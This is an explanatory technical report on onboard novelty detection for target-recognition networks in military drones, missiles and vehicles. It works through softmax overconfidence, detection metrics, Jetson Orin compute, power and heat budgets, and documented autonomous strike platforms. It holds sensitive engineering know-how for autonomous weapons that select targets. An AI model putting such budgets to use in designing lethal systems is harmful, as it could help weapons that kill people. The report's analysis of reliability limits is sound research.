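# Compute, power and latency limits on novelty detection aboard drones, munitions and military vehicles

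## What does a novelty detector do on board?

Some drones, guided munitions and military vehicles carry neural networks that recognise objects in camera images, such as people, trucks, tanks and obstacles. Such a network learns from labelled example images and is reliably accurate only on images that resemble them. It still returns an answer for other images, often with a high confidence score. A novelty detector scores how much each input differs from the training data, so that the rest of the system can discount answers that the training data barely supports. The research literature mostly calls it an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. Inputs from the same population as the training data are called in-distribution, or familiar, and all others are called out-of-distribution, or novel.

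The novelty detector runs on the same small computer and limited power supply as the network it monitors, and both must finish within the same deadline of tens of milliseconds. Most published measurements of such detectors come from civilian drones, robots and ordinary photo datasets, so anyone choosing one for a weapon or a military vehicle has to extrapolate from civilian figures.

### The path of one camera frame

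Military engineers call the recognition task automatic target detection and recognition. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), this means finding people and vehicles, including tanks and military trucks, in images taken from the air and from the ground. Some of the targets are small or partly hidden. The study tested publicly available networks as released and after further training on VisDrone, a civilian collection of drone images.

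A drone's camera delivers each frame as a grid of pixel values. A neural network called an object detector draws boxes around regions that may hold a target and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Some systems then pass each box to a second network, a classifier, which refines the label. Unmanned Systems Technology, a trade publication, summarises an account of this arrangement by Sightline Intelligence, a vendor of vision systems for defence, in which engineers tune the object detector to miss as little as possible and leave the finer sorting to the classifier. A tracker links the boxes across successive frames, and simple rules on size, motion and persistence discard implausible results. The remaining detections go to an operator's display or to the guidance computer, which steers towards the object or around it.

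A novelty detector can run before or after the object detector. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses both placements in a civil aviation task, where a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, finds the runway during landing. Before the network runs, one monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach path in the system's specification. Another measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the image, and rejects the frame if any of these is at the extreme of its range in the training images. After the network runs, another monitor compares the logits (the raw class scores) behind each box with those of correct detections in training.

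The meaning of a flag depends on where the check is made. A check on the pixels responds only to the input, while a check on the logits responds both to how unusual the input is and to how the network handles it, and the flag doesn't show which of the two triggered it. Dario and colleagues would therefore give checks on logits a different name, although most papers call both kinds OOD detection. Logits are attractive on a small computer because the network has already calculated them.

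A ground station with a bigger computer could do this work if the frames reached it, but jamming cuts that link and cuts off the operator too. Military Times reports that every Ukrainian drone company it spoke with leaves the final strike decision to a human operator. That safeguard depends on the operator still seeing what the drone's camera sees. Civilian drones can face a similar constraint without jamming. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) points out that monitoring may have to run on board because the response has to come quickly. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) and *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) mention responses to a flag, including calling in a human,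 using other sensors and starting a more conservative fallback, such as breaking off an approach.

### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

A separate score would be unnecessary if the network's own confidence fell whenever the input was strange. It often does not, and the reason lies partly in the last step of the calculation. A classifier produces one logit for each class on its list. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to one:

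pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i and pᵢ is the resulting "probability". Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and it has no output for "none of these". For example, if the logits for tank, truck and car are 5, 1 and 0, the output for tank is 97.6%. It is also 97.6% if the logits are −5, −9 and −10, a poor match for all three classes.

Qendro, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefit of the Doubt*, demonstrated the effect with a five-layer network that recognises six human activities, such as cycling and climbing stairs, from accelerometer and gyroscope readings. On real test data, the network was highly confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and it remained highly confident when they fed it random numbers. Although this was a very small network using motion sensors, softmax works the same way on images, and the same failure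 occurs there.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny colour photographs in 100 classes. They set a cut-off on softmax confidence that 95% of familiar photographs passed, and 95.4% of images made of random noise passed too. A different network, trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 set, let through only 0.3% of the noise images. Overconfidence varies a great deal with the network and its training data, so a developer has to measure it for the network that will be used on board.

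Hein and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation. They studied networks built from ReLU units, a common component that passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. An input that moves ever further from the training data, in almost any direction, ends up in a region that extends to infinity. There the logits grow at different rates, so the gap between the largest and the others widens without limit and the softmax confidence approaches 100%. The proof requires a mild condition on the network's weights and inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. It explains why confidence tends to be high far from the training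 data, but it does not give an error rate for a camera.

Softmax confidence can still help detect novel inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using the highest softmax output as a simple novelty score, because it tends to be lower on novel inputs than on familiar ones. They also showed that the score is misleading on its own. A score of 90% may be low for one network and ordinary for another, so it is only meaningful when compared with the same network's scores on familiar data.

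The US Air Force ran into the problem in 2021, when an experimental targeting system was about 25% accurate but reported 90% confidence. "It was confidently wrong," Major General Daniel Simpson said, according to Military Times. Both figures come from Simpson's remarks to a reporter, so they are more useful as an example of the failure than as a measurement of it.

### New objects and new conditions

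The Air Force targeting AI described in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* was trained on one sensor's oblique view of a single surface-to-surface missile. It failed when given another sensor's almost vertical view of several missiles. Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the class is familiar but its appearance has changed. Snow also causes this shift. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, manages about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. Maven does not run aboard a drone or a munition, but a small onboard network is unlikely to cope better with snow missing from its training images.

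Semantic shift is the appearance of a class that was not in the training data, such as a tank seen by a network trained to tell cars from buses. Whether an object counts as semantic shift also depends on how the classes are defined. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* merged civilian and military vehicles into a single "vehicle" class, so a tank would be an unusual-looking member of a known class.

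Researchers disagree about whether a novelty detector should flag a familiar object in unusual conditions, such as a tank in snow, because they want the flag for different purposes. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the stricter usage, in which only new classes count as novel and the classifier is expected to handle changes in lighting or image quality. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes detecting new classes from failure detection, where a flag on a familiar object is right if the classifier would have got the object wrong. Failure detection seems more useful for a weapon or a vehicle, because flagging every tank in snow helps if the network mislabels most of them but is a nuisance if it usually labels them correctly.

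Existing detectors do not reliably distinguish new classes of object from familiar objects whose appearance has changed. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods, though meant to find new classes, relied heavily on changes in appearance and so could easily flag familiar objects under new conditions. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark, includes a test for this problem, in which a detector must flag new classes but accept changed versions of the old ones.

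A network can also classify an unfamiliar input correctly. Almansour and Tonguz trained networks on one collection of aerial scenes and tested them on another, using only the classes the two had in common. The accuracy of one small network, ResNet-18, fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, which is a serious drop, but it still labelled most of the shifted images correctly. Dario and colleagues stress that networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs, which a novelty detector can't be expected to catch.

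Novelty is also harder to detect when it resembles the training data. *COOkeD* uses "near novelty" for a new class whose images otherwise look like the training images, and "far novelty" for one whose images also differ markedly in appearance. For a network trained on daylight photographs of several types of tank, an unfamiliar type photographed by the same camera in the same light is near, while a fishing boat in a thermal image is far. Liang and colleagues found that detection worsened as the novel images grew more similar to the familiar ones. A detector that reliably rejects random noise may therefore still miss a new armoured vehicle, which is probably the more common problem in the field.

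### Scores, thresholds and the two meanings of FPR95

A novelty detector gives each input a number, the novelty score, and flags the input if the number exceeds a threshold. Suppose ten familiar and ten novel frames receive these invented scores, on a scale where higher means stranger:

| Group | Novelty scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 5, 8, 12, 15, 18, 22, 27, 33, 41, 72 |
| Novel | 25, 38, 47, 55, 61, 66, 70, 78, 85, 93 |

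The familiar frame at 72 might be a known tank under snow, and the novel frame at 25 a new vehicle that closely resembles an old one. No threshold gets all twenty right:

| Flag scores above | Familiar frames flagged | Novel frames accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 72 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The twenty frames form 100 pairs of one novel and one familiar frame, and the novel frame scores higher in 89 of them, so the AUROC is 0.89. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

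A platform in operation has to use one threshold, and a detector with a good AUROC can still perform badly at that threshold. The CIFAR-100 network that passed 95.4% of the noise images had an AUROC of 0.82 on the same test. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare novel inputs are. At a threshold of 50, the invented detector catches 70% of novel frames and flags 10% of familiar ones. If ten of 1,000 frames (about half a minute of video) were novel, it would raise seven correct flags and 99 false ones.

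FPR95 is the false positive rate at the single strict threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Papers define it in two opposite ways, depending on which group they call positive.

Liang and colleagues count familiar inputs as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the share of novel inputs it wrongly accepts (FPR95). *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same definition. With only ten familiar frames, the detector must accept all ten to reach 95%, so the threshold is 72 and the FPR95 is 70%.

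Hendrycks and colleagues treat novel inputs as the positive class. They set the threshold to catch 95% of novel inputs, and their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that raise a false alarm at that threshold. In the example, the threshold drops to 24 and the FPR95 is 40%.

The difference between the two definitions is easy to overlook because lower is better under both and the AUROC is 0.89 under both, but they measure different failures. If FPR95 counts novel inputs accepted, it is the share of novel inputs the detector misses when the crew tolerates false alarms on 5% of familiar frames, which at 30 frames a second is still 90 alarms a minute. If it counts familiar inputs flagged, it is the share of familiar frames on which the crew must tolerate false alarms to catch 95% of novel inputs.

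Some reported error rates can be read in two ways. Almansour and Tonguz report an AUROC of 0.724 and an FPR95 of 83% for the highest softmax output on their shifted aerial scenes, but their main text does not specify which group is positive. The FPR95 could mean that 83% of the shifted scenes passed as familiar, or that 83% of the familiar scenes set off an alarm.

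## How much time, power and memory does the platform leave for it?

Several of the autonomous weapons in the news in 2026 carry the same commercial computer, NVIDIA's Jetson Orin module. It is a small circuit board with a general-purpose processor (CPU), a graphics processor (GPU) that does most of the neural-network arithmetic, and memory that both share. A novelty detector can use only what the recognition network leaves over, which on the smallest modules is plenty of memory but very little time.

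### The computers on board

Makers rate these computers in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. NVIDIA publishes two ratings for each module. The "sparse" rating is for networks in which half the weights are zeros that the chip can skip, and the "dense" rating, half as large, is for ordinary networks. The "up to 40 TOPS" that NVIDIA quoted when it launched the Orin Nano was the sparse rating. A later software update, Super Mode, raised the clock speeds of the same chips.

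| Module | Memory bandwidth | GPU, dense 8-bit TOPS | Fixed-function accelerator, dense 8-bit TOPS | Power modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano 8 GB, original | 68 GB/s | 20 | none | 7, 15 W |
| Orin Nano 8 GB, Super Mode | 102 GB/s | 33 | none | 15, 25 W, uncapped |
| Orin NX 16 GB, original | 102 GB/s | 30 | 20 | 10, 15, 25 W, uncapped |
| Orin NX 16 GB, Super Mode | 102 GB/s | 38 | 40 | 10, 15, 25, 40 W, uncapped |

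A fixed-function accelerator is a circuit that runs a short list of common network operations very efficiently. Other operations have to run on the GPU or CPU. NVIDIA rates its version, the deep learning accelerator, for 8-bit integer arithmetic, though it can also run networks more slowly in 16-bit precision. In Super Mode, the accelerator supplies just over half of the Orin NX's rated 8-bit operations, but a novelty score that needs an unsupported operation can't use that capacity. The Orin Nano has no such accelerator, so the recognition network and the novelty detector share one GPU unless the detector is light enough for the CPU.

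Developers have to plan from measured processing times, because a GPU's rated speed is a poor guide to how long one image takes. YOLOv8n, the smallest network in the YOLOv8 family of object detectors, needs about 8.7 billion operations per image, according to *Design and Structural Validation of a Micro-UAV with On-Board Dynamic Route Planning* (Ravikumar, Sundhar and Vijayakumar, 2025). NVIDIA rates the original Orin Nano's GPU at 10 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so an image would take under a millisecond at that speed. *A Performance Analysis of You Only Look Once Models* (Rey, Bernardos and colleagues, 2025) measured 26.7 ms. Small networks rarely keep a GPU fully busy, and the rating doesn't include the time needed to move data in and out of memory.

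Rey and colleagues trained YOLOv8n to find a small ground robot in pictures from an indoor drone. They timed the network by itself on 5,000 images of 640 × 640 pixels. Then they timed the whole loop, in which the drone sent video to a ground station, the station passed each frame to the computer under test, and the computer returned the result.

| Computer and precision | One pass | Whole loop | Power | Energy per pass |
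|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, 32-bit | 118 ms | not completed | 5.4 W | 0.74 J |
| Orin Nano, 16-bit | 26.7 ms | 49.7 ms | 7.4 W | 0.21 J |
| Orin Nano, 8-bit | 23.2 ms | 48.8 ms | 7.5 W | 0.19 J |
| Orin NX, 16-bit | 17.4 ms | 34.2 ms | 10.9 W | 0.20 J |
| Orin NX, 8-bit | 15.2 ms | 30.0 ms | 10.3 W | 0.18 J |

The loop took roughly twice as long as the network alone. Part of the difference is communication, because the computer was not on the drone, but Rey and colleagues think better frame capture and data handling would reduce the overhead. They tried twelve combinations of module, network size and precision in the loop, and only the 8-bit YOLOv8n on the Orin NX kept up with 30 frames a second. The 8-bit version was less accurate than the original, scoring 0.72 instead of 0.84 on a standard measure for object detectors where 1.0 is perfect.

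The Raspberry Pi 5, a cheaper hobbyist board without a GPU suited to this work, draws less power than the Jetsons but takes so long that each pass uses more than three times as much energy. In the full loop, its delays made the drone's control unstable, and Rey and colleagues could not finish the test. Ravikumar and colleagues had better results with the same board on a search-and-rescue quadcopter of under 2 kg, where YOLOv8n took 48 ms a frame. Their images had a quarter fewer pixels, which explains only part of the difference in speed. They simulated their search routes at 5 m/s, a speed at which the drone moves only 24 cm during a pass.

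Memory is less of a constraint for networks this small. The YOLOv8n file that Scaleout, a Swedish software company, uses on its drones is about 10.7 MB, according to Ultralytics, the network's developer. Ten copies would take up just over 1% of an Orin Nano's 8 GB, although each running copy also needs working memory for its intermediate results. Processing time would limit how many networks a detector could use on this module long before storage did.

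### Platforms documented in 2026

The most detailed public figures for a military drone come from Scaleout's own *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). It describes a test at −18 °C in Karlskoga, Sweden, in which an Airolit S1 drone ran YOLOv8n on an Orin Nano. The drone looked for three kinds of vehicle (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle), chose one and steered towards it without an operator in the loop during the pursuit. It flew at about 20 m/s, and its camera ran at 30 frames a second. Scaleout wanted each result within 30 ms, because a late detection puts the target in the wrong place, and reports that the inference pipeline's latency stayed at about 30 ms throughout.

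Nobody outside the company appears to have checked these figures. The post does not give the module's power mode or make clear whether the 30 ms includes the camera's exposure and readout. Rey and colleagues' measurements on the same module make 30 ms plausible for the network, but their times for the whole loop suggest that the full delay from camera to steering could be longer.

Scaleout's website (*Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*) lists a winter demonstration in 2026 with BAE Systems Bofors, the Swedish artillery and weapons maker. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, also mentions a public demonstration with Bofors at −18 °C in the TechRadar interview *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’*. In September, Downing (2026) reported in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* that the Swedish start-up's drones could pick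 and bomb targets without human input. Amir (2026) added in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. The timing figures come from Scaleout's February post and may not describe the flight in those news reports.

Scaleout acknowledges that arctic conditions, camouflage and new kinds of target will degrade a network over time, and that heavy fog challenged its own network. It responds by retraining the network on images from the field and sending the new version to the drones. During a flight, the software averages successive estimates of a target's position and gives more weight to confident detections. That helps when a blurred view lowers the network's confidence, but unfamiliar inputs often cause confident mistakes, which would get the same weight as correct detections.

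On 12 August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) announced that specialists had identified a module from the same family, a Jetson Orin, in the S-71 Monochrome, a Russian air-launched cruise missile. The agency said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, the module resembles an Orin NX.

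There is more direct evidence from a cheaper weapon, the Molniya attack drone. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators found Orin modules in Molniya wreckage from Zaporizhzhia, including the remains of a drone that killed three people at a petrol station on 6 July. The modules were unencrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that specified which objects to attack. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* says they concluded that the system could make the final strike decision without a human.

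DroneXL counts the Molniya as the fourth Russian weapon family that Ukrainian investigators have tied to the module. Two of the others are the V2U drone, covered in Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*, and a Shahed variant, covered in UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech*. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that it does not sell Jetson modules in Russia or design them for military use, and that it cannot track resold ones. All the findings come from one side in the war. They indicate how much computing power the weapons had, but not whether any of them checked for unfamiliar inputs.

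### A budget for one frame

Scaleout's figures allow a rough estimate of the time available. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 ms, and at 20 m/s the drone travels 0.67 m in that time. The recognition network takes about 30 ms. If the stages run one after another, about 3 ms is left for tracking, position estimates, steering and any novelty detector.

Even those 3 ms are uncertain. In the loop that Rey and colleagues tested, the standard deviation of the Orin Nano's total time was between 4.6 and 12.2 ms, depending on the network and its precision. With that much variation, many frames would exceed their time limit before a novelty detector started running.

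If the module draws 15 W while it works, the higher of the original Orin Nano's two power modes, a 30 ms pass uses 0.45 J and 30 passes a second average 13.5 W. This is a cautious estimate, because Rey and colleagues measured about half that energy for the same network on the same module. But it covers only the module, and the electronics site Hackster reports in *NVIDIA Unveils the Jetson Orin Nano Super* that the draw at the wall is noticeably higher than the module's power target.

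Pipelining, in which different processors work on different frames at the same time, lets the system process more frames per second but does not shorten the delay for each one. Suppose a novelty detector needs 20 ms and runs on a second processor, such as the fixed-function accelerator of an Orin NX. While it checks the first frame, the GPU works on the second. Each stage takes less than 33 ms, so the system keeps up with the camera. However, the flag for the first frame still comes 50 ms after the frame arrived. By then the drone has flown a metre, and the steering may have acted on an unchecked detection.

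The benefit also depends on having a second processor. If both stages run on the Orin Nano's only GPU, each frame takes 50 ms to process but a new one arrives every 33 ms, so the system has to drop frames.

The network needs little battery energy on a short flight. Scaleout says its drone covered a range of 5 km, which takes about four minutes at 20 m/s. At 13.5 W, the network would use less than 1 watt-hour over that flight, a small fraction of what a laptop battery holds.

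Heat can be a tighter limit, because it can slow the computer. In the uncapped power mode, NVIDIA's modules lower their clock speed when they exceed their thermal limit. A 30 ms pass would fill the whole frame if it took only 11% longer. A lower power mode avoids overheating but is slower from the start. In NVIDIA's own tests on the Orin Nano 8 GB, larger image networks ran 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast in Super Mode as in the original, lower-power mode. The cold at Karlskoga would have helped cool the drone's computer, which might have to run slower in summer heat.

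### When a flag comes too late

A flag is useful only if the platform still has room to act on it:

distance remaining > speed × (detection delay + decision delay + abort delay)

The distance starts at the platform's position when the camera took the frame. The detection delay runs from that moment until the detector raises a flag. The decision delay is the time a rule or a person takes to respond, and the abort delay is the time the platform needs to steer clear.

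Take a drone at 20 m/s whose flag arrives after 50 ms. Its software waits for three flagged frames in a row, to avoid reacting to a single false alarm, which adds 67 ms. Swerving clear takes another second. These delays are assumptions, but they show which terms matter:

| Case | Total delay | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drone at 20 m/s, automatic abort | 1.12 s | 22 m |
| Drone at 20 m/s, operator takes 2 s to decide | 3.05 s | 61 m |
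| Missile at 250 m/s, automatic abort, same delays | 1.12 s | 279 m |

The drone covers one of its 22 metres during the detector's 50 ms, and a detector that took 20 ms longer would add only 40 cm. At drone speeds, the abort itself and any human decision take up most of the distance. The deadline of tens of milliseconds comes mainly from the steering, which shares a processor with the detector and needs a new target position for nearly every frame. Scaleout's steering loop runs 30 to 50 times a second.

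The drone also gets closer to the vehicle while it waits for a better view. A distant vehicle covers few pixels, and the details that distinguish an unfamiliar type from a familiar one may be visible only at close range. The most reliable novelty flag could therefore come when the drone has little room left to abort.

### Small drones, munitions and vehicles

On a small drone, carrying a computer can take more power than running it. Hellander told TechRadar that "every processor competes with propulsion, sensing and communications". The Neousys FLYC300, an Orin NX mission computer for drones, weighs 300 g, UST Media reports. Adding it to a 2 kg quadcopter would raise the weight by 15%. With the same rotors, the power needed to hover rises with weight to the power of 1.5, so it would go up by about 23%. A quadcopter that hovered on 200 W would need about 47 W more, over three times the 13.5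 W for the computing. A bare module with a light heat sink would weigh less, but a novelty detector that fits on the existing computer still has a large advantage over one that requires a second.

Extra weight is less of a problem for a fixed-wing drone because its wings carry the load, but it also tends to fly faster, which leaves less time for each metre it travels.

Many guided missiles use thermal batteries, which stay inert in storage, start at launch and supply power for a short, fixed time. The designer has to size the battery for everything that will run in flight. An extra 13.5 W load uses about 4 kJ (1.1 watt-hours) over a five-minute flight, which is again modest. All of it turns into heat inside a sealed body without a fan. If none escaped, 4 kJ would warm a 200 g aluminium heat sink by about 22 °C, so on a short flight the heat sink could absorb it all.

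The heat sink alone could not absorb the processor's heat on a long flight. Tom's Hardware gives the S-71 Monochrome's range as up to 300 km. At an assumed 250 m/s, flying that far would take 20 minutes, and the processor would release 16 kJ, enough to warm the same heat sink by 90 °C. The designer would have to conduct the heat into the missile's structure or switch on the network only near the target. Switching it on late would leave the novelty detector less time to gather evidence before the missile is too close to abort.

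Unit cost also matters more in a munition, because each one destroys its computer. NVIDIA launched the Orin Nano modules at prices from $199, and Tom's Hardware found an Orin NX at a German retailer for €685, including tax. These commercial prices exclude ruggedising and testing. Adding a second Orin Nano to each of 10,000 munitions would cost about $2 million at the launch price. Each module would add little to the price of an expensive cruise missile, but proportionally much more to that of a cheap drone like the Molniya.

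Military vehicles can draw power from an engine and carry heavier equipment. NVIDIA's *Back to School* page lists the Jetson AGX Orin at 275 trillion operations a second (TOPS), about four times the Orin Nano in Super Mode. The newer AGX Thor is rated at 2,070 trillion, but in sparse 4-bit arithmetic, so the two ratings are not comparable. A Thor developer kit starts at $3,499, which is easier to justify in a vehicle that lasts for decades than in a munition.

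Computers that draw more power produce more heat, which has to be removed. Systel's Kite-Strike II, a rugged computer that uses the AGX Orin, meets military standards for shock, interference and power supply, according to UST Media. Systel's Brian Russell names heat removal among the "severe trade-offs" in building such systems. Dust and water usually make it impractical to cool the electronics by blowing outside air over them, so the case has to shed the heat.

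A vehicle can have several times a drone's computing power without having more time per image for a novelty detector, because its computer also has more work to do. Six cameras at 30 frames a second would deliver 180 frames a second, or one every 5.6 ms. If a 30 ms pass became four times faster, in line with the AGX Orin's rating, it would take 7.5 ms, which is too slow to keep up. Processing several images together recovers some of that time, and a slow-moving vehicle can manage with fewer frames. Mapping, radar and route planning also need some of the remaining computing time.

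### What the Jetson Orin Nano 2 changes

In August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced the Jetson Orin Nano 2, which it expects to release in the first half of 2027. The module has 8 GB of memory, like its predecessor, and is rated at 78 TOPS. NVIDIA claims it has twice the inference performance of the Orin Nano in Super Mode, and uses 40% less power at equal performance in the 15 W mode. Since 15 W is 40% less than 25 W, the second claim probably means the new module at 15 W matches the old one at 25 W.

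The published specifications do not fully explain the doubling. The new rating of 78 TOPS is only 16% above the old sparse rating of 67 TOPS, and memory bandwidth rises by 18%, to 120 GB/s, according to the computer maker Premio's *What Is NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano 2?*. The doubling is more plausible if the new rating is dense, because the old dense rating was 33 TOPS, but NVIDIA has not specified in its announcement whether the new rating is dense or sparse.

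If the doubling held for Scaleout's network, a pass would take 15 ms instead of 30, leaving 18 ms of each frame free instead of 3. That would be enough for a substantial novelty detector or a second pass of the same network. The gain could well be smaller, because part of a small network's running time goes to handling images and moving data rather than arithmetic.

Developers may also use the time for other tasks. NVIDIA promotes the new module for language and vision-language models, and the car-parts supplier Aptiv plans to pair it with surround-view cameras and radar. Military Aerospace's *Aptiv supports NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano 2 for edge AI systems* notes that electrical power, cooling, weight and space stay limited as computing grows.

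Larger models would quickly use up the gain. In NVIDIA's tests on the current Orin Nano, Grounding DINO, an object detector that finds whatever a text prompt describes, ran at 6.2 frames a second in Super Mode. At twice that speed, each frame would still take about 80 ms, well over the budget even before a novelty detector runs. Memory could also become scarce. A language model with eight billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes about 4 GB, half the new module's memory.

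## Why are ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout expensive to run on board?

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both need several network passes per image to measure how much the outputs differ. An ensemble runs several separately trained networks, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly with random parts of it switched off. Researchers often compare novelty detectors that need less compute against these two methods. On Scaleout's drone, one pass of the recognition network takes about 30 of the 33 ms between frames, which leaves too little time for a second pass.

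### How an ensemble produces a novelty score

Most current work follows the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which trains M copies of one network design on the same data, with M = 5 as the suggested default. Each copy, or member, starts from different random weights and processes the training examples in a different order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each member its own random sample of the data, but such a sample leaves out about 37% of the examples, and the results were worse.

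All the members of an ensemble learn to fit the training images, so their predictions are usually similar on inputs like those images. Training constrains them much less on unfamiliar inputs, where their different starting weights can lead to different predictions.

The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' softmax outputs:

p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ

Here pₘ is the list of class probabilities from member m. A novelty score can compare this average with the individual outputs by means of entropy, H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. The disagreement D is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

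D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of each member's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Dividing the sum by M gives D, so both definitions rank images in the same order.

Suppose three members classify two images as tank, truck or car and produce these invented probabilities:

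| | Members agree | Members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 (tank, truck, car) | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Member 2 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| Member 3 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 |
| Average | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Average of the entropies | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Disagreement D | 0 | 0.70 |

Every member is 90% confident about both images, so no single network's confidence could show that the second image is a problem.

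If all three members instead gave each class a probability of one third, the entropy of the average would still be 1.10, but each member's entropy would also be 1.10, so D would be zero. This could happen when a familiar vehicle appears too blurred to identify. Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the data and more training would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, which D is meant to isolate, comes from what the network has not learned.

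The separation is unreliable in practice. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, reviewed such methods for medical signals and concluded that current methods cannot adequately measure the two kinds separately in classification. They cite evidence that high aleatoric uncertainty hides epistemic uncertainty. The formula allows this. If every member gave one third to each class for an unfamiliar vehicle in thick fog, D would be zero and the detector would miss the vehicle. The entropy of the average would still be high, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used it as their score when they tested ensembles on unfamiliar classes, but a detector using that score would also flag the blurred but familiar vehicle.

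Each extra ensemble member needs as much computation as the one before but usually contributes less. In one set of tests on ImageNet, a large photo collection, a single network misclassified 22.2% of images, five members 19.1% and ten members 18.7%. Going from five members to ten doubled the computation but reduced the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points. These figures measure accuracy on familiar classes, so novelty detection could improve at a different rate.

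### How Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble

Dropout began as a training technique that sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The computer runs the same image through the network T times, each time with a new random selection of units set to zero, then averages the outputs and measures their spread. The disagreement formula works here too, with passes in place of members.

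In one experiment, Gal and Ghahramani rotated a handwritten 1 in steps to make 12 images and ran a small digit classifier 100 times on each. The classifier's answer changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. For the images it labelled 5, the softmax outputs varied so widely from pass to pass that the researchers advised against accepting the label.

Monte Carlo dropout was derived as an approximation to Bayesian inference, in which each weight has a range of plausible values instead of a single one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights, particularly when nobody has tuned the dropout rate to the training data. The two views differ on how to interpret the spread of the predictions, but the method needs repeated passes through the network under either one.

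Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth graphs but found that ten could give a reasonable estimate. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, notes that Monte Carlo dropout often needs more passes than more sophisticated sampling methods to produce answers varied enough to be useful.

### What the extra passes cost

M passes take M times the arithmetic and about M times the energy of one pass. If they run one after another, they also take M times as long. Running them in parallel can keep the delay the same as for one pass, but the computer then needs M times the working memory for intermediate results and enough processing units to do all the arithmetic at once. An ensemble also has to store M sets of weights, while Monte Carlo dropout stores one.

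The previous section's estimates for Scaleout's drone (30 ms and 0.45 J per pass, 30 frames a second, 20 m/s) give these costs when the passes run in sequence:

| | One pass | Five-member ensemble | Thirty dropout passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 30 ms | 150 ms | 900 ms |
| Distance flown meanwhile | 0.6 m | 3 m | 18 m |
| Energy per frame | 0.45 J | 2.25 J | 13.5 J |
| Power needed to process every frame | 13.5 W | 67 W | 405 W |
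| Frames per second on one module | 33 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Stored weights (YOLOv8n) | 10.7 MB | 53.5 MB | 10.7 MB |

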